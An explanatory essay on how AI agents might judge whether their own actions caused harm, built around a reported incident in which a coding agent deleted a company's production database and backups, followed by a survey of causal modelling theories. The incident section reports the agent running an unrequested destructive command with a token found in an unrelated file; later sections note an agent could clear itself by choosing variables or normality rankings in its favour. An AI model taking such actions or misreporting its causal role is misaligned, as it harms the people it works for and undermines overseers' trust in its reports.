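# Can AI agents judge whether their own actions caused a harm?

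## What it means to have caused a harm

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, such as by editing files, running commands and sending requests to outside services. When something breaks afterwards, people often ask the agent itself whether its action caused the damage. This is a question of actual causation, which is whether one particular event brought about one particular outcome. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over how to judge actual causation, and computer scientists have more recently defined it mathematically.

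### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), published by ABC News, retells the events and adds a statement from the hosting company, Railway.

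The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking anyone, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway. For that it needed an API token (a string of characters that works as a password between programs), and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, Railway's interface executed it without requiring confirmation, and nine seconds later the production data was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old.

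Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation and, against its own rules, had run a destructive command that nobody requested. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane called the reply a confession, while Farrant (2026) called it an apology in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*. Other agents have since produced similar replies, including one that had deleted 48,000 files, described in *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

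The confession is fairly good evidence that the agent broke its rules, but weak evidence of what caused the loss. It leaves out the token's excessive authority, the interface that deleted data immediately, and where Railway kept the backups, all of which the damage depended on.

Other people's accounts filled in those gaps, each with a different emphasis. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup design. Railway's engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, answered that narrower tokens had been available and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access possible, though he conceded that Railway's own set-up process made this the easy choice. He also disclosed that the same deletion ordered from Railway's dashboard would have waited 48 hours and could have been undone. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported that critics on social media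 faulted PocketOS for letting the agent reach too much; Crane replied that he "didn't give it access, it found it". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the harm only to the agent's "autonomous decision".

These people mostly disagree about which condition should be called the cause, and hardly at all about the order of events. Crane and Abdelwahab do contradict each other on whether Railway's tokens could be restricted.

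### Four questions in one

"Who caused this?" runs together at least four questions, and the PocketOS case has a different answer to each.

Was the agent's request an actual cause of the outage? Almost certainly yes, and nobody involved has denied it.

An agent judging whether it caused a harm also has to identify the harm, and in this case the answer changed within days. On Saturday, Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone. By Monday, Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway had kept off-site disaster backups, which the deletion had only made look unavailable on screen. The remaining harms were an outage of more than 30 hours, rental firms with customers at the counter and no record of who they were, and a day of rebuilding bookings from payment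 histories and emails. An agent that reported a permanent loss of data on Saturday would have identified the cause correctly but misjudged the harm.

Causation is all-or-nothing, but an agent that caused a harm can be more or less responsible for it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern illustrates this with an election. On his definition, everyone who votes for the winner is a cause of the victory, but a voter in an 11–0 win is less responsible for it than a voter in a 6–5 win, where changing a single vote would have reversed the result.

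Whether an agent is to blame depends on what it knew or ought to have known. Halpern gives the example of a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, and the doctor may be fully responsible for it in the sense just given. But if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, he should perhaps not be blamed. Most of the PocketOS confession concerns blame. Guessing, not checking and not reading the documentation are failings of knowledge and care, and a list of them can be entirely accurate without establishing what else the loss depended on.

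Actual causation can also be confused with general causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "the drought caused the famine", a claim about one drought and one famine, with "drowsy driving causes crashes", a claim about a kind of behaviour. The second can be true even if a burst tyre caused a particular drowsy driver's crash. Similarly, it may well be true that agents with access tokens that grant too many permissions cause data loss, but this would not show that a given agent caused a given loss. A language model will have read many general claims like these, but to judge whether its own action caused a harm, it needs a claim about that action and that harm.

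### Causal models and the but-for test

Halpern's approach to the particular question begins with a causal model: a set of variables, with equations that fix how each depends on the others. A very small model of the PocketOS case has two. Let D be 1 if the agent sends the delete request and 0 if it does not. Let O be 1 if there is an outage and 0 if there is none. The equation is

O = D

so that the outage happens exactly when the agent sends the request. Whatever led the agent to send it (the mismatch, the instructions, the model's training) stays outside the model as background, and simply sets D to 1.

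The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves every other equation as it was. Setting D to 0 therefore makes O equal to 0 as well. But setting O to 0, as Railway did in effect when it restored the database, leaves D at 1, because the request that started the outage had still been sent. Halpern suggests that the asymmetry between cause and effect comes from this asymmetry in the equations.

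Halpern defines causes using a model that already contains causal relations, which may look circular. He replies that the model's equations record only what would happen under interventions, which people can usually agree on, and that we still have to work out from them what caused a particular event.

The simplest way to judge causation is the but-for test: C caused E if E would not have happened without C. David Hume stated the idea in 1748, and Halpern describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury law. To apply it in the model, one checks that C and E both happened, then sets C to 0 and sees whether E also becomes 0. The agent's request counts as a cause under this test.

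The test must keep the past as it was until just before the event in question and let only what follows change. David Lewis, the philosopher whose 1973 theory set off the modern debate, ruled out "backtracking", which is reasoning from a changed event to a different past. An example is arguing that if the agent had not sent the request, it must have had working credentials, so the staging job would have gone smoothly. An intervention enforces the same rule automatically, since it overrides the equation for D and changes nothing upstream.

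So far the test agrees with the confession. But the two-variable model could hardly have given any other result, because the agent's request is the only candidate in it. Add T, which is 1 if the token has the authority to delete volumes, and N, which is 1 if the interface deletes at once instead of waiting 48 hours. The outage now needs all three:

O = min(D, T, N)

All three variables were 1, and setting any one of them to 0 makes O 0, so the agent's request, the token's authority and the instant deletion each pass the but-for test. The agent and its critics can therefore all be right about the causes they name, and one party's confession doesn't rule out the other causes. However, the equation assumes that an agent with a weaker token would have given up. Abdelwahab remarks that agents tend to keep going after they make a mistake. If this agent would have kept searching and found a second,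 stronger token, then the first token's authority fails the but-for test.

### Three kinds of case that defeat the test

That last possibility points to a general weakness in the but-for test, which can fail when something else was about to cause the same outcome. Nobody has described a second process that was about to wipe PocketOS's data that Friday, so this case is fairly easy, but many others are harder.

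**Overdetermination** occurs when two or more causes operate together and each alone would have been enough. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a lit match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have started the fire. With M for the match, L for the lightning and F for the fire, the equation is F = max(M, L). Changing either M or L to 0 while the other stays at 1 leaves F at 1, so under the but-for test neither the match nor the lightning caused the fire, which is left without a cause. Most people find that absurd, but Lewis thought that people have no clear judgments about such cases and declined to test his theory on them.

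In cases of **preemption**, one cause produces an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle, but her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken it without her. In other versions the backup never starts, as when a second assassin sees the first one fire and lowers his gun.

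A natural repair is to describe the outcome more finely, but doing this in every case would count too many things as causes. Without Suzy, the bottle would have shattered a moment later, which could be called a different shattering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives Lewis's objection, in which a man eats dinner and then drinks poison, and his full stomach makes him die more slowly. The time and manner of his death depend on the dinner, so the dinner becomes a cause of it. An agent working from a log with millisecond timestamps would be very prone to this mistake, since almost anything that ran on the machine will have slightly shifted the moment of the crash.

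Preemption is also harder than overdetermination, as their equations show. With one variable for each throw and one for the bottle, the Suzy and Billy story has the same equation as the forest fire, since the bottle breaks if either child throws. That model doesn't distinguish the child who broke the bottle from the child who missed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that in both patterns, changing any single candidate doesn't change the outcome.

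**Omission.** When the candidate cause is a failure to act, the but-for test errs in the opposite direction, by counting too many causes. Suppose a gardener who was supposed to water someone's flowers does not, and they die. They would have lived if he had watered them, so his omission passes the test. But they would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, so her omission passes too, as does that of everyone else who could have watered them. Lewis accepted this and held that we merely have no reason to mention the Queen. Others want a further condition on causes, for instance that the omission departs from what people normally do or are supposed to do. The philosopher David Armstrong denied that absences cause anything.

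This applies to software too. Much of the PocketOS confession is a list of omissions: the agent did not verify, read or ask. Railway's missing confirmation step is another omission. The data might have survived if the agent or Railway had taken any of these steps, but it might also have survived if other people had done any of a great many other things that week.

### What an agent needs the judgment for

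An agent can make practical use of a sound causal judgment whether or not it can be morally at fault.

Knowing what caused a harm is most obviously useful in reporting. A report that names only the agent's decision, as the OECD entry does, leads readers to fix the agent and leave the token and the interface unchanged. Repair requires more detailed causal knowledge, because whoever undoes the damage has to know what the action changed and what it left alone. For PocketOS, the valuable fact was that backups had survived the deletion. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. The confession, though candid, did not help with the recovery.

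What anyone learns from an incident also depends on the causes they assign to it. Railway concluded that its interface should hold every deletion for 48 hours, and made that change. An agent that concludes only that it must never guess has addressed just one of several causes, and addressing that one might not prevent the next loss.

An agent can also use the same equations before it acts, to predict what would happen if it sent the request. If its later explanation is accurate, the PocketOS agent had a model of sorts, in which deleting a staging volume left production untouched, but that model was wrong. The agent said it had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments, and according to Crane, the company's documentation includes a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

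## Turning an incident log into a causal model

An agent reviewing an incident usually has to build its causal model from a log of which commands ran, when, and with what result. The log doesn't show what would have happened if a command had not run, so the agent has to specify that in the model's equations.

A small invented incident can illustrate the steps. A company keeps its customer records in a single database. At 02:00 an AI agent deletes them during a maintenance job. At 02:05 a clean-up script starts. Because of a bug, it would have deleted the same records, but it finds none and stops. In the morning somebody asks the agent whether it caused the loss.

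### Choosing the events

The agent begins by picking out the events that might matter and giving each one a variable. This choice limits every later answer. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, notes that a model of a forest fire with no variable for unattended campfires cannot identify a campfire as the cause. On his definition, nothing the modeller leaves in the background can be a cause either, so oxygen does not count as a cause of the fire if the modeller takes it for granted. That is usually convenient, but an agent could clear itself in the same way without noticing. If it leaves its own command in the background and gives variables only to the script and the database, no test of the model can identify the command as a cause.

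No list of variables is uniquely correct. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, imagine a traffic accident for which an engineer blames the road design, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the nearby pub and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. A model can support any of these answers, depending on its variables. According to *Causes and Explanations*, which Halpern wrote with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the choice of variables depends partly on what the model is for. A company that wants to know whether the agent or the script destroyed customer records needs variables only for the two commands and their effects. To prevent a repeat, it would add a variable for the permission that let the agent delete the records.

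Some choices of variables are wrong, though. Jenn McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* collects the rules everyone in the field accepts. The values of one variable must exclude each other and cover all the possibilities, and different variables must stand for distinct events. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the need for distinct events with a model that has one variable for Martha saying "hello" and another for her saying it loudly. No intervention could make her say it loudly without saying it. An agent would make the same mistake if it used one variable for "ran a command" and another for "ran a delete command".

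Anything that changes over time needs more than one variable. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will start a fire. With a single variable F for "there is a fire" and C for "he goes camping", the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C, which have no solution. Separate variables for a May fire and a June fire remove the contradiction. The customer records raise the same problem, because the script can delete only what is still there at 02:05. A single variable for "the records are gone" would have to be both an input to the script's deletion and its result. The agent therefore needs five variables:

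- A = 1 if the agent sends its delete command at 02:00
- S = 1 if the faulty script runs at 02:05
- AD = 1 if the agent's command deletes the records
- SD = 1 if the script deletes the records
- L = 1 if the records are gone by morning

### Writing the equations

With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the equations are

AD = A

SD = S ∧ ¬AD

L = AD ∨ SD

The agent's command deletes the records if the agent sends it. The script deletes them if it runs and the command has not already deleted them. The records are gone if either the command or the script deleted them.

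Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once the agent has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are right, and that someone could in principle check them. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) adds that some choices of variable give no well-defined equations. For example, "the agent touched the database" would be a bad variable because what happens to the records depends on whether the agent read or deleted them.

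The equation for SD is the hardest to justify from the log. It implies that the script would have deleted the records if they had still been there, but the script deleted nothing that night. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the script's code or an earlier run.

Another approach looks for causes directly in the history of actions. In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, Liu and Belle (2025) object that structural equations lack any notion of time and do not distinguish actions from effects. Their method removes the suspected actions from the history, along with any later actions that this makes impossible (a robot cannot drop a block it never picked up), and checks whether the outcome still occurs. This suits a log well, but it needs rules for when each action is possible and what it changes, so the agent has to know about as much as with structural equations. The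 method also doesn't remove the problem of a backup cause, because the script can still delete the records when only the agent's command is removed.

### Recording the values and choosing an alternative

The log gives A = 1 and S = 1. Solving the equations in order gives AD = 1, SD = 0 and L = 1. The agent can check this against the log, which should show that the script deleted no rows.

Next, the agent needs to compare what happened with the result of setting A to 0. That gives AD = 0, SD = 1 and L = 1, so the company would have lost the records anyway, five minutes later.

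The modeller has to decide what A = 0 means. The agent might have done nothing, asked a human first, or copied the records elsewhere before deleting them. One value can cover several of these if they lead to the same result. But a copy would have let the company recover its data, so a model that includes copying needs a third value. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a stuck front door that opens only when pushed hard. Two values are enough for the push until the modeller adds a burglar alarm that any push sets off. The model then needs separate values for no push, a gentle push and a hard push.

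The outcome variable L also carries an assumption, because both of its values, lost and intact, require the records to have existed. Even if the agent had created the records at midnight, the model could not count their creation as a cause of their loss, which seems right. Halpern and Hitchcock use the same reasoning to explain why a man's birth is not a cause of his death at 79.

Whether an action counts as a cause sometimes depends on how far the alternatives considered may depart from what happened. McDonald discusses a lever that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, where both tracks lead to the same station. If there could have been only one train, "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" are not distinct events, and pulling the lever did not cause the train to arrive. If there might have been a second train, the two can be separate variables, and pulling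 the lever counts as a cause. Most people would say the lever made no difference to the arrival, but McDonald finds that the accepted rules don't determine how many trains to allow for.

### Three variations on the incident

Small changes to the story turn preemption into overdetermination or omission.

For overdetermination, suppose the agent's command and the script run inside one transaction, a group of database commands that take effect together. Neither deletion comes first, and either would have been enough on its own.

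To model an omission, suppose the agent deletes nothing, but sees an alert about the script before 02:05 and raises no alarm. Let R be 1 if the agent raises an alarm. An engineer would then stop the script in time. In a harder version, the engineer's pager is also down. Let P be 1 if the pager works, so the engineer stops the script only if R and P are both 1.

| Variant | Equations | Actual values | If only the agent's choice changes |
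|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | AD = A; SD = S ∧ ¬AD; L = AD ∨ SD | A = 1, S = 1, AD = 1, SD = 0, L = 1 | Records still lost |
| Overdetermination | L = A ∨ S | A = 1, S = 1, L = 1 | Records still lost |
| Omission | L = S ∧ ¬R | S = 1, R = 0, L = 1 | Records survive |
| Omission, pager down | L = S ∧ ¬(R ∧ P) | S = 1, R = 0, P = 0, L = 1 | Records still lost |

The pager variant is also overdetermined, though less obviously. While the script is running, either the agent's silence or a pager outage is enough for the records to be lost, and both occurred.

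### What a coarse model hides

An agent might leave out AD and SD to save time. In the preemption variant, substituting them into the equation for L gives L = A ∨ (S ∧ ¬A), which simplifies to L = A ∨ S, the overdetermination equation. The shorter model still gives the right value of L for every combination of A and S. But A and S are interchangeable in it, so any test that uses only this model must treat the agent's command and the script alike, even though the script never deleted anything.

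The story of Suzy and Billy raised the same difficulty. Halpern and Hitchcock solve it by adding variables for whether each rock hits. ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their hits, and BS for the bottle shattering. The equations become SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH and BS = SH ∨ BH. The preemption variant above has the same form.

They conclude that, in general, a model can show which of two candidates was the cause only if it includes a variable whose value depends on which one it was. In a murder trial with two gunmen, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered, and in a log, it might be the number of rows each command deleted. An agent without such evidence cannot tell whether it preempted the script or acted together with it, and should say so.

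Halpern and Hitchcock show that a model needs separate variables for whether Suzy's rock hit and whether Billy's did. A single variable H, with H = 1 for Suzy's rock and H = 0 for Billy's, cannot represent both rocks hitting or neither. In their version with H, the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw under any circumstances. Many incident forms have a similar field, such as "deleted by", with room for only one name.

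To decide how much detail a model needs, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest looking at the paths of influence. Adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire changes nothing, since it lies on an existing path. The variables for the hits create a new path, on which Suzy's throw affects the bottle by stopping Billy's rock from hitting it. AD and SD create the same kind of path for the agent and the script.

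### Same equations, different verdicts

A further problem is that two stories can share the same equations and still seem to call for different verdicts. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the man survives. He survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote, so the equation is the same as for the forest fire. Most people would say that the lightning and the match both caused the fire, but not that the antidote caused the man's survival. The philosopher Ned Hall published a similar example in 2007. Any definition that uses only the equations must get one of the two stories wrong, and the most common solution is to add a normality ranking. An agent that locked the customer records on a night when no faulty script was due, and then reported that it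 had saved them, would be like a bodyguard who claimed that his antidote had saved the man.

The ranking gives each possible course of events a number, with 0 for the ordinary and higher numbers for the strange. A candidate counts as a cause only if the alternative used to show that the outcome depends on it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Halpern gives the example of a hospital with 100 doctors, where the doctor assigned to treat a patient forgets and the patient stays ill. This course of events has rank 2. The assigned doctor's failure is a cause because the alternative in which he treats the patient has rank 1, which is more normal. The other 99 doctors' failures are not causes because an alternative in which one of them treats the patient has rank 3, which is less normal.

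The verdict is very sensitive to how the scenarios are ranked. In the coffee example, Halpern and Hitchcock give rank 1 both to antidote without poison, which is what happened, and to poison without antidote, which is the alternative the test requires. They conclude that the antidote was not a cause. But their rule allows ties, so on these ranks the antidote still counts as a cause. To get the verdict they want, poisoning has to rank as stranger than a needless antidote. Someone has to set that ranking by hand, though it is easy to defend.

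"Normal" also has several meanings. Halpern and Hitchcock list what happens most often, what morality requires, what an institution's policies allow and how a part is supposed to work. If a script has had the same bug for years, its behaviour is normal in the sense of being frequent, even though the script isn't working as it should. They admit that a modeller could make any causal claim false in the model by ranking the actual events as more normal than every relevant alternative. An agent that ranked the normality of its own conduct could excuse itself this way.

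In *Cause without Default*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) rejected adding normal or "default" values to causal models. Fischer sets out their case in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*. They complained that these values "come close to a free parameter" in an otherwise precise formalism. They argued that when norms sway people's causal judgments, this is a bias and not part of what causation means. They also thought better models would make the ranking unnecessary. For instance, a suitable model would include only possibilities that we take seriously, so it would leave out the Queen's failure to water the flowers.

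Fischer accepts their criticism about identical equations, but replies that deciding which possibilities are serious already depends on a sense of what is normal. Someone who believed that watering was the Queen's job, not the gardener's, would leave the gardener out, so the odd belief would distort the model itself. He prefers to keep the ranking separate from the equations, so that people who disagree can tell whether they disagree about the facts or the norms. For an agent reporting on itself, this seems to me the better argument, because a reader can reject the agent's ranking and keep its equations.

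Anyone who does without a ranking still needs a rule for choosing models. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* proposes that a model must include any variable that carries part of one event's influence on another. In the coffee story, a natural candidate is whether the antidote neutralised any poison, which it did not, because there was none. With this variable added, the story no longer resembles the forest fire. It has the same equations as the preemption variant, with the antidote in place of the script that found nothing to delete.

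Adding variables to a causal model can make its results unstable. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that as variables are added, whether an event counts as a cause can switch between yes and no infinitely often, even when each new variable preserves all the relations among the old ones. If the model also takes normality into account, a new variable can change the answer from yes to no, but no later variable can change it back.

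### When the agent is unsure of the equations

So far the agent has known how everything works, but in practice it often won't. Halpern handles this by assigning a probability to each combination of model and background facts that might be correct. The probability that the agent's command was a cause is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which it counts as a cause. Suppose that the row counts are missing and the clocks on the two machines disagree. The agent might assign a probability of 0.7 to its own command having come first, 0.2 to both having taken effect together, and 0.1 to the script having come first and left nothing for the agent's command to delete. If overdetermining causes count as causes, the agent should assign a probability of 0.9 (0.7 + 0.2) to its command having caused the loss.

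The script may occasionally crash for unknown reasons. Halpern prefers to keep the equations deterministic and to gather the unknown factors into a background variable U, which here would be 1 on nights when the script would work. The equation becomes SD = S ∧ U ∧ ¬AD. The agent doesn't know what U was that night, but it assumes that U had a definite value. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), however, argues that even simple cases can give rise to chancy models that no realistic variables would make deterministic.

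The alternative is to let the equations themselves be indefinite. Sander Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drops the assumption that the inputs to an equation always fix a single result. An equation may instead return a set of possible values. If the script runs and the records are still there, SD can be 0 or 1:

SD ∈ {0, 1} if S = 1 and AD = 0; otherwise SD = 0

If the agent had not sent its command, the script might have deleted the records, or it might have crashed and left them intact. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) defines dependence so that an outcome depends on an event if the outcome might have been different without the event. By this definition, the loss depends on the agent's command, although it did not when the script was certain to work.

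Chance events that have already happened keep their results as long as their inputs stay the same. Suppose that in the omission variant the script could have crashed but ran to the end. The agent should conclude that the company would still have lost the records if the agent had worded an unrelated email differently. It should not imagine the script running again with a fresh chance of crashing. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (Barbero, 2023) uses almost identical models but defines "what if" differently, by considering situations in which an outside intervention enforces the change.

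Beckers also uses indefinite equations when the doubt is about the model rather than chance. In the rock-throwing story, he removes the influence of Billy's hit on the bottle, so that the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it and otherwise may or may not shatter. The bottle might then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. He allows such a removal only if it completely cuts off one variable's influence on another. This rules out removing the influence of Suzy's hit, because her hit would still affect the bottle through Billy's.

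A set of possible values doesn't include how likely each one is. A script that crashes one night in a thousand has the same equation as one that crashes every other night, and in both cases the loss depends on the agent's command. An agent with years of logs would know how often the script crashes and ought to report it. Beckers has begun to add probabilities to these models, but considers that work far from finished.

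## Philosophical tests for preemption and overdetermination

In the preemption variant of the invented incident, the agent did not cause the loss under the but-for test, because the faulty script would have deleted the customer records five minutes later anyway. Most people would still say that the agent caused the loss, and several replacements for the but-for test are designed to give that result.

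### Chains of dependence

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, argued that any event that passes the but-for test is a cause, but that not every cause has to pass it. In his account, an event C can cause another event E through a chain of events, each of which would not have happened without the one before it, even if E would have happened without C.

This works for a slightly altered incident. Suppose that the database queues the agent's command until 02:10, and that accepting the command cancels the clean-up script. The equations are

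AD = A

SD = S ∧ ¬A

L = AD ∨ SD

The script would have deleted the records without the agent's command, so the loss (L) does not depend on the command (A). But L depends on the queued command (AD), which depends on A. If the queued command had failed at 02:10, the records would have survived, because the database had already cancelled the script. This chain of dependence from A through AD to L makes the agent's command a cause. No chain leads from the script to the loss, because the script never deleted anything. Philosophers call this early preemption, because something stops the backup before the successful process has finished.

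To suppose that the deletion had not happened, Lewis would keep the command and imagine that it somehow failed to cause the deletion. The command would still cancel the script. A critic might object that without the deletion, the agent would not have sent the command, so the script would have run. Lewis rejects this reasoning as backtracking.

A chain can also connect an effect to a cause that made it less likely. In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis imagines throwing a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one, which happens to work. Throwing the switch caused the effect even though it lowered the effect's probability. Suppose the script works on 99 nights out of 100 and a queued command on only 50. By sending its command, the agent roughly halved the risk of loss, but if the command then worked, the agent caused the loss. An agent that only compared the two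 risks would wrongly conclude that it had not caused the loss.

In the original incident, nothing cancels the script. It runs and finds no records, so the middle equation is SD = S ∧ ¬AD. This difference defeats Lewis's account. If the agent's deletion had failed, the script would have found the records and deleted them, so L no longer depends on AD. Adding finer steps, such as the database parsing the command or locking the table, doesn't help, because the script would have deleted the records if any of those steps had failed. This is late preemption, and the standard example is Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Hall points out in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the bottle's shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock being at any particular point on its path.

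We could count Suzy's throw as a cause because it affected when and how the bottle broke, but this test counts too many things as causes, as Lewis's story of the dinner and the poison showed. Lewis also doubted that there is a fact about how much an event can change and still be the same event. If a singer has laryngitis, we can say that the concert should have been postponed, or that it should have been cancelled and a different one arranged, and mean the same thing. The test can also miss causes, as in a case Hall credits to the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors, a computer and a propulsion system, which would have corrected for any deviation in Suzy's throw and broken the bottle at exactly the same moment in exactly the same way. Suzy's throw still broke the bottle, but it made no difference to when or how the bottle broke. Such a backup is less far-fetched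 in software, where engineers build standby systems to take over without any visible change in the output.

Chains of dependence can also make an irrelevant event count as a cause. Suppose pulling a lever sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and both tracks lead to the same station. The train's presence on the right-hand track depends on the lever. Its arrival depends on its being there, because once the lever has been pulled, a train that wasn't on the right-hand track wouldn't be on any track. So by Lewis's rule, pulling the lever caused the arrival. An agent that sent a harmful request through one of two equivalent servers could likewise conclude that its choice of server caused the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis eventually proposed a fairly radical revision of his theory because of doubts about its treatment of preemption.

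### Holding part of what happened fixed

Halpern and Pearl took a different approach, which is to keep part of the actual course of events in place while changing the candidate cause. They published one definition in 2001 and a revised one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In the modified definition, C, which may be one event or several taken together, is an actual cause of E if it meets three conditions:

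- **AC1.** C and E both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold every variable in W at its actual value and set C to some other value, E does not happen.
- **AC3.** C is minimal, so no smaller part of C meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

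To test the agent's command in the preemption variant, put SD in W and hold it at 0, since the script in fact deleted nothing. Then set A to 0. AD becomes 0, SD stays at 0, and L becomes 0. The records survive, so the agent's command is a cause.

The same procedure shows that the script was not a cause. Setting S to 0 leaves A and AD at 1, so the records are still gone. The records would survive without the script only if AD were 0, but AD was 1, and the definition lets us hold variables only at their actual values. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) makes the same point about the rock-throwing example, where we may hold Billy's miss fixed but may not suppose that Suzy missed.

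Holding SD at 0 describes a situation that the equations rule out, in which the script runs, finds the records and leaves them alone. Beckers asks why anybody should care what would happen in that situation, and complains that the debate has almost ignored the question. He answers that the model might be wrong. An agent usually has only the simplest model that fits its evidence, and a dependence that appears when it ignores the backup might turn out to be real. That is a good reason for an agent that has never seen the script work to consider the situation. It seems weaker for an agent that has tested the script a hundred times, even though that agent's command looks just as much like the cause of the loss.

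In the overdetermination variant, both deletions take effect in one transaction and L = A ∨ S. Setting A to 0 changes nothing while S is 1, and there is no other variable to hold fixed, so the agent's command alone is not a cause. The same is true of the script. Setting both to 0 saves the records, and no smaller change would, so the cause is the pair. Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause" and remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts.

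### Why the versions disagree

Under the 2005 definition, each of the two commands is a cause by itself, because we can set the variables in W to values they did not actually have. If we set S to 0, the loss depends on the agent's command. The same argument works for the script's command.

Without a limit on this freedom, the script would also count as a cause in the preemption variant, because the loss depends on S when A is set to 0. The 2005 definition therefore adds a second test. With the candidate cause in place, E must still happen when we change any subset of the variables in W and return any subset of the remaining variables to their actual values. The script fails this test because the records survive when S is 1, A is 0 and SD is returned to its actual value of 0.

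| Candidate cause | But-for test | Lewis's chains | 2005 definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's command, script cancelled | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Agent's command, script finds nothing | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Script, in either of those cases | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Agent's command, one transaction with the script | Not a cause | Lewis set such cases aside | Cause | Part of a cause |

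Each revision answered counterexamples to the previous version. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, describe the counterexample from Mark Hopkins and Pearl that led to the 2001 version being replaced. A prisoner will die if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but only C shoots. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death because, if B had shot and C had not, the death would have depended on it. The 2005 definition avoids this result by also requiring that the prisoner still die when only C's action is changed. He would survive in that case, because nobody would shoot.

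Imagined values continued to cause problems after 2005. Halpern gives the example of an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. The two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the winner's victory. But if we add a third candidate who receives no votes, the older definitions count those two voters as causes, because they let us imagine eight of the winner's supporters defecting to the third candidate. The modified definition does not allow this, because nobody actually defected.

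The modified version also separates two cases that the 2005 version treats alike. If a fire needs both lightning and a match, the modified version counts each as a cause, but if either is enough, it counts only the two together as a cause. Halpern presents this distinction as an advantage, though he concedes that the older definitions arguably also have an advantage in calling each one a cause when either is enough.

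### What to report when definitions differ

An agent can often avoid choosing a definition. Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions, and that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both earlier ones. In the transaction case, the agent should report that its command and the script together caused the loss, and that either would have been enough, so withholding its command alone would not have saved the records. This report is compatible with all three versions. "My command was not a cause of the loss" is correct under the modified definition, but most readers would think it meant the command had nothing to do with the loss.

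For preemption, the agent should also say which variables it held fixed. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) calls these variables the contingency set and describes a causal claim as contingent on their values. Here the agent would say that its command caused the loss, given that the script deleted nothing. The reader then learns about the script, which could still delete the records after the company restores them.

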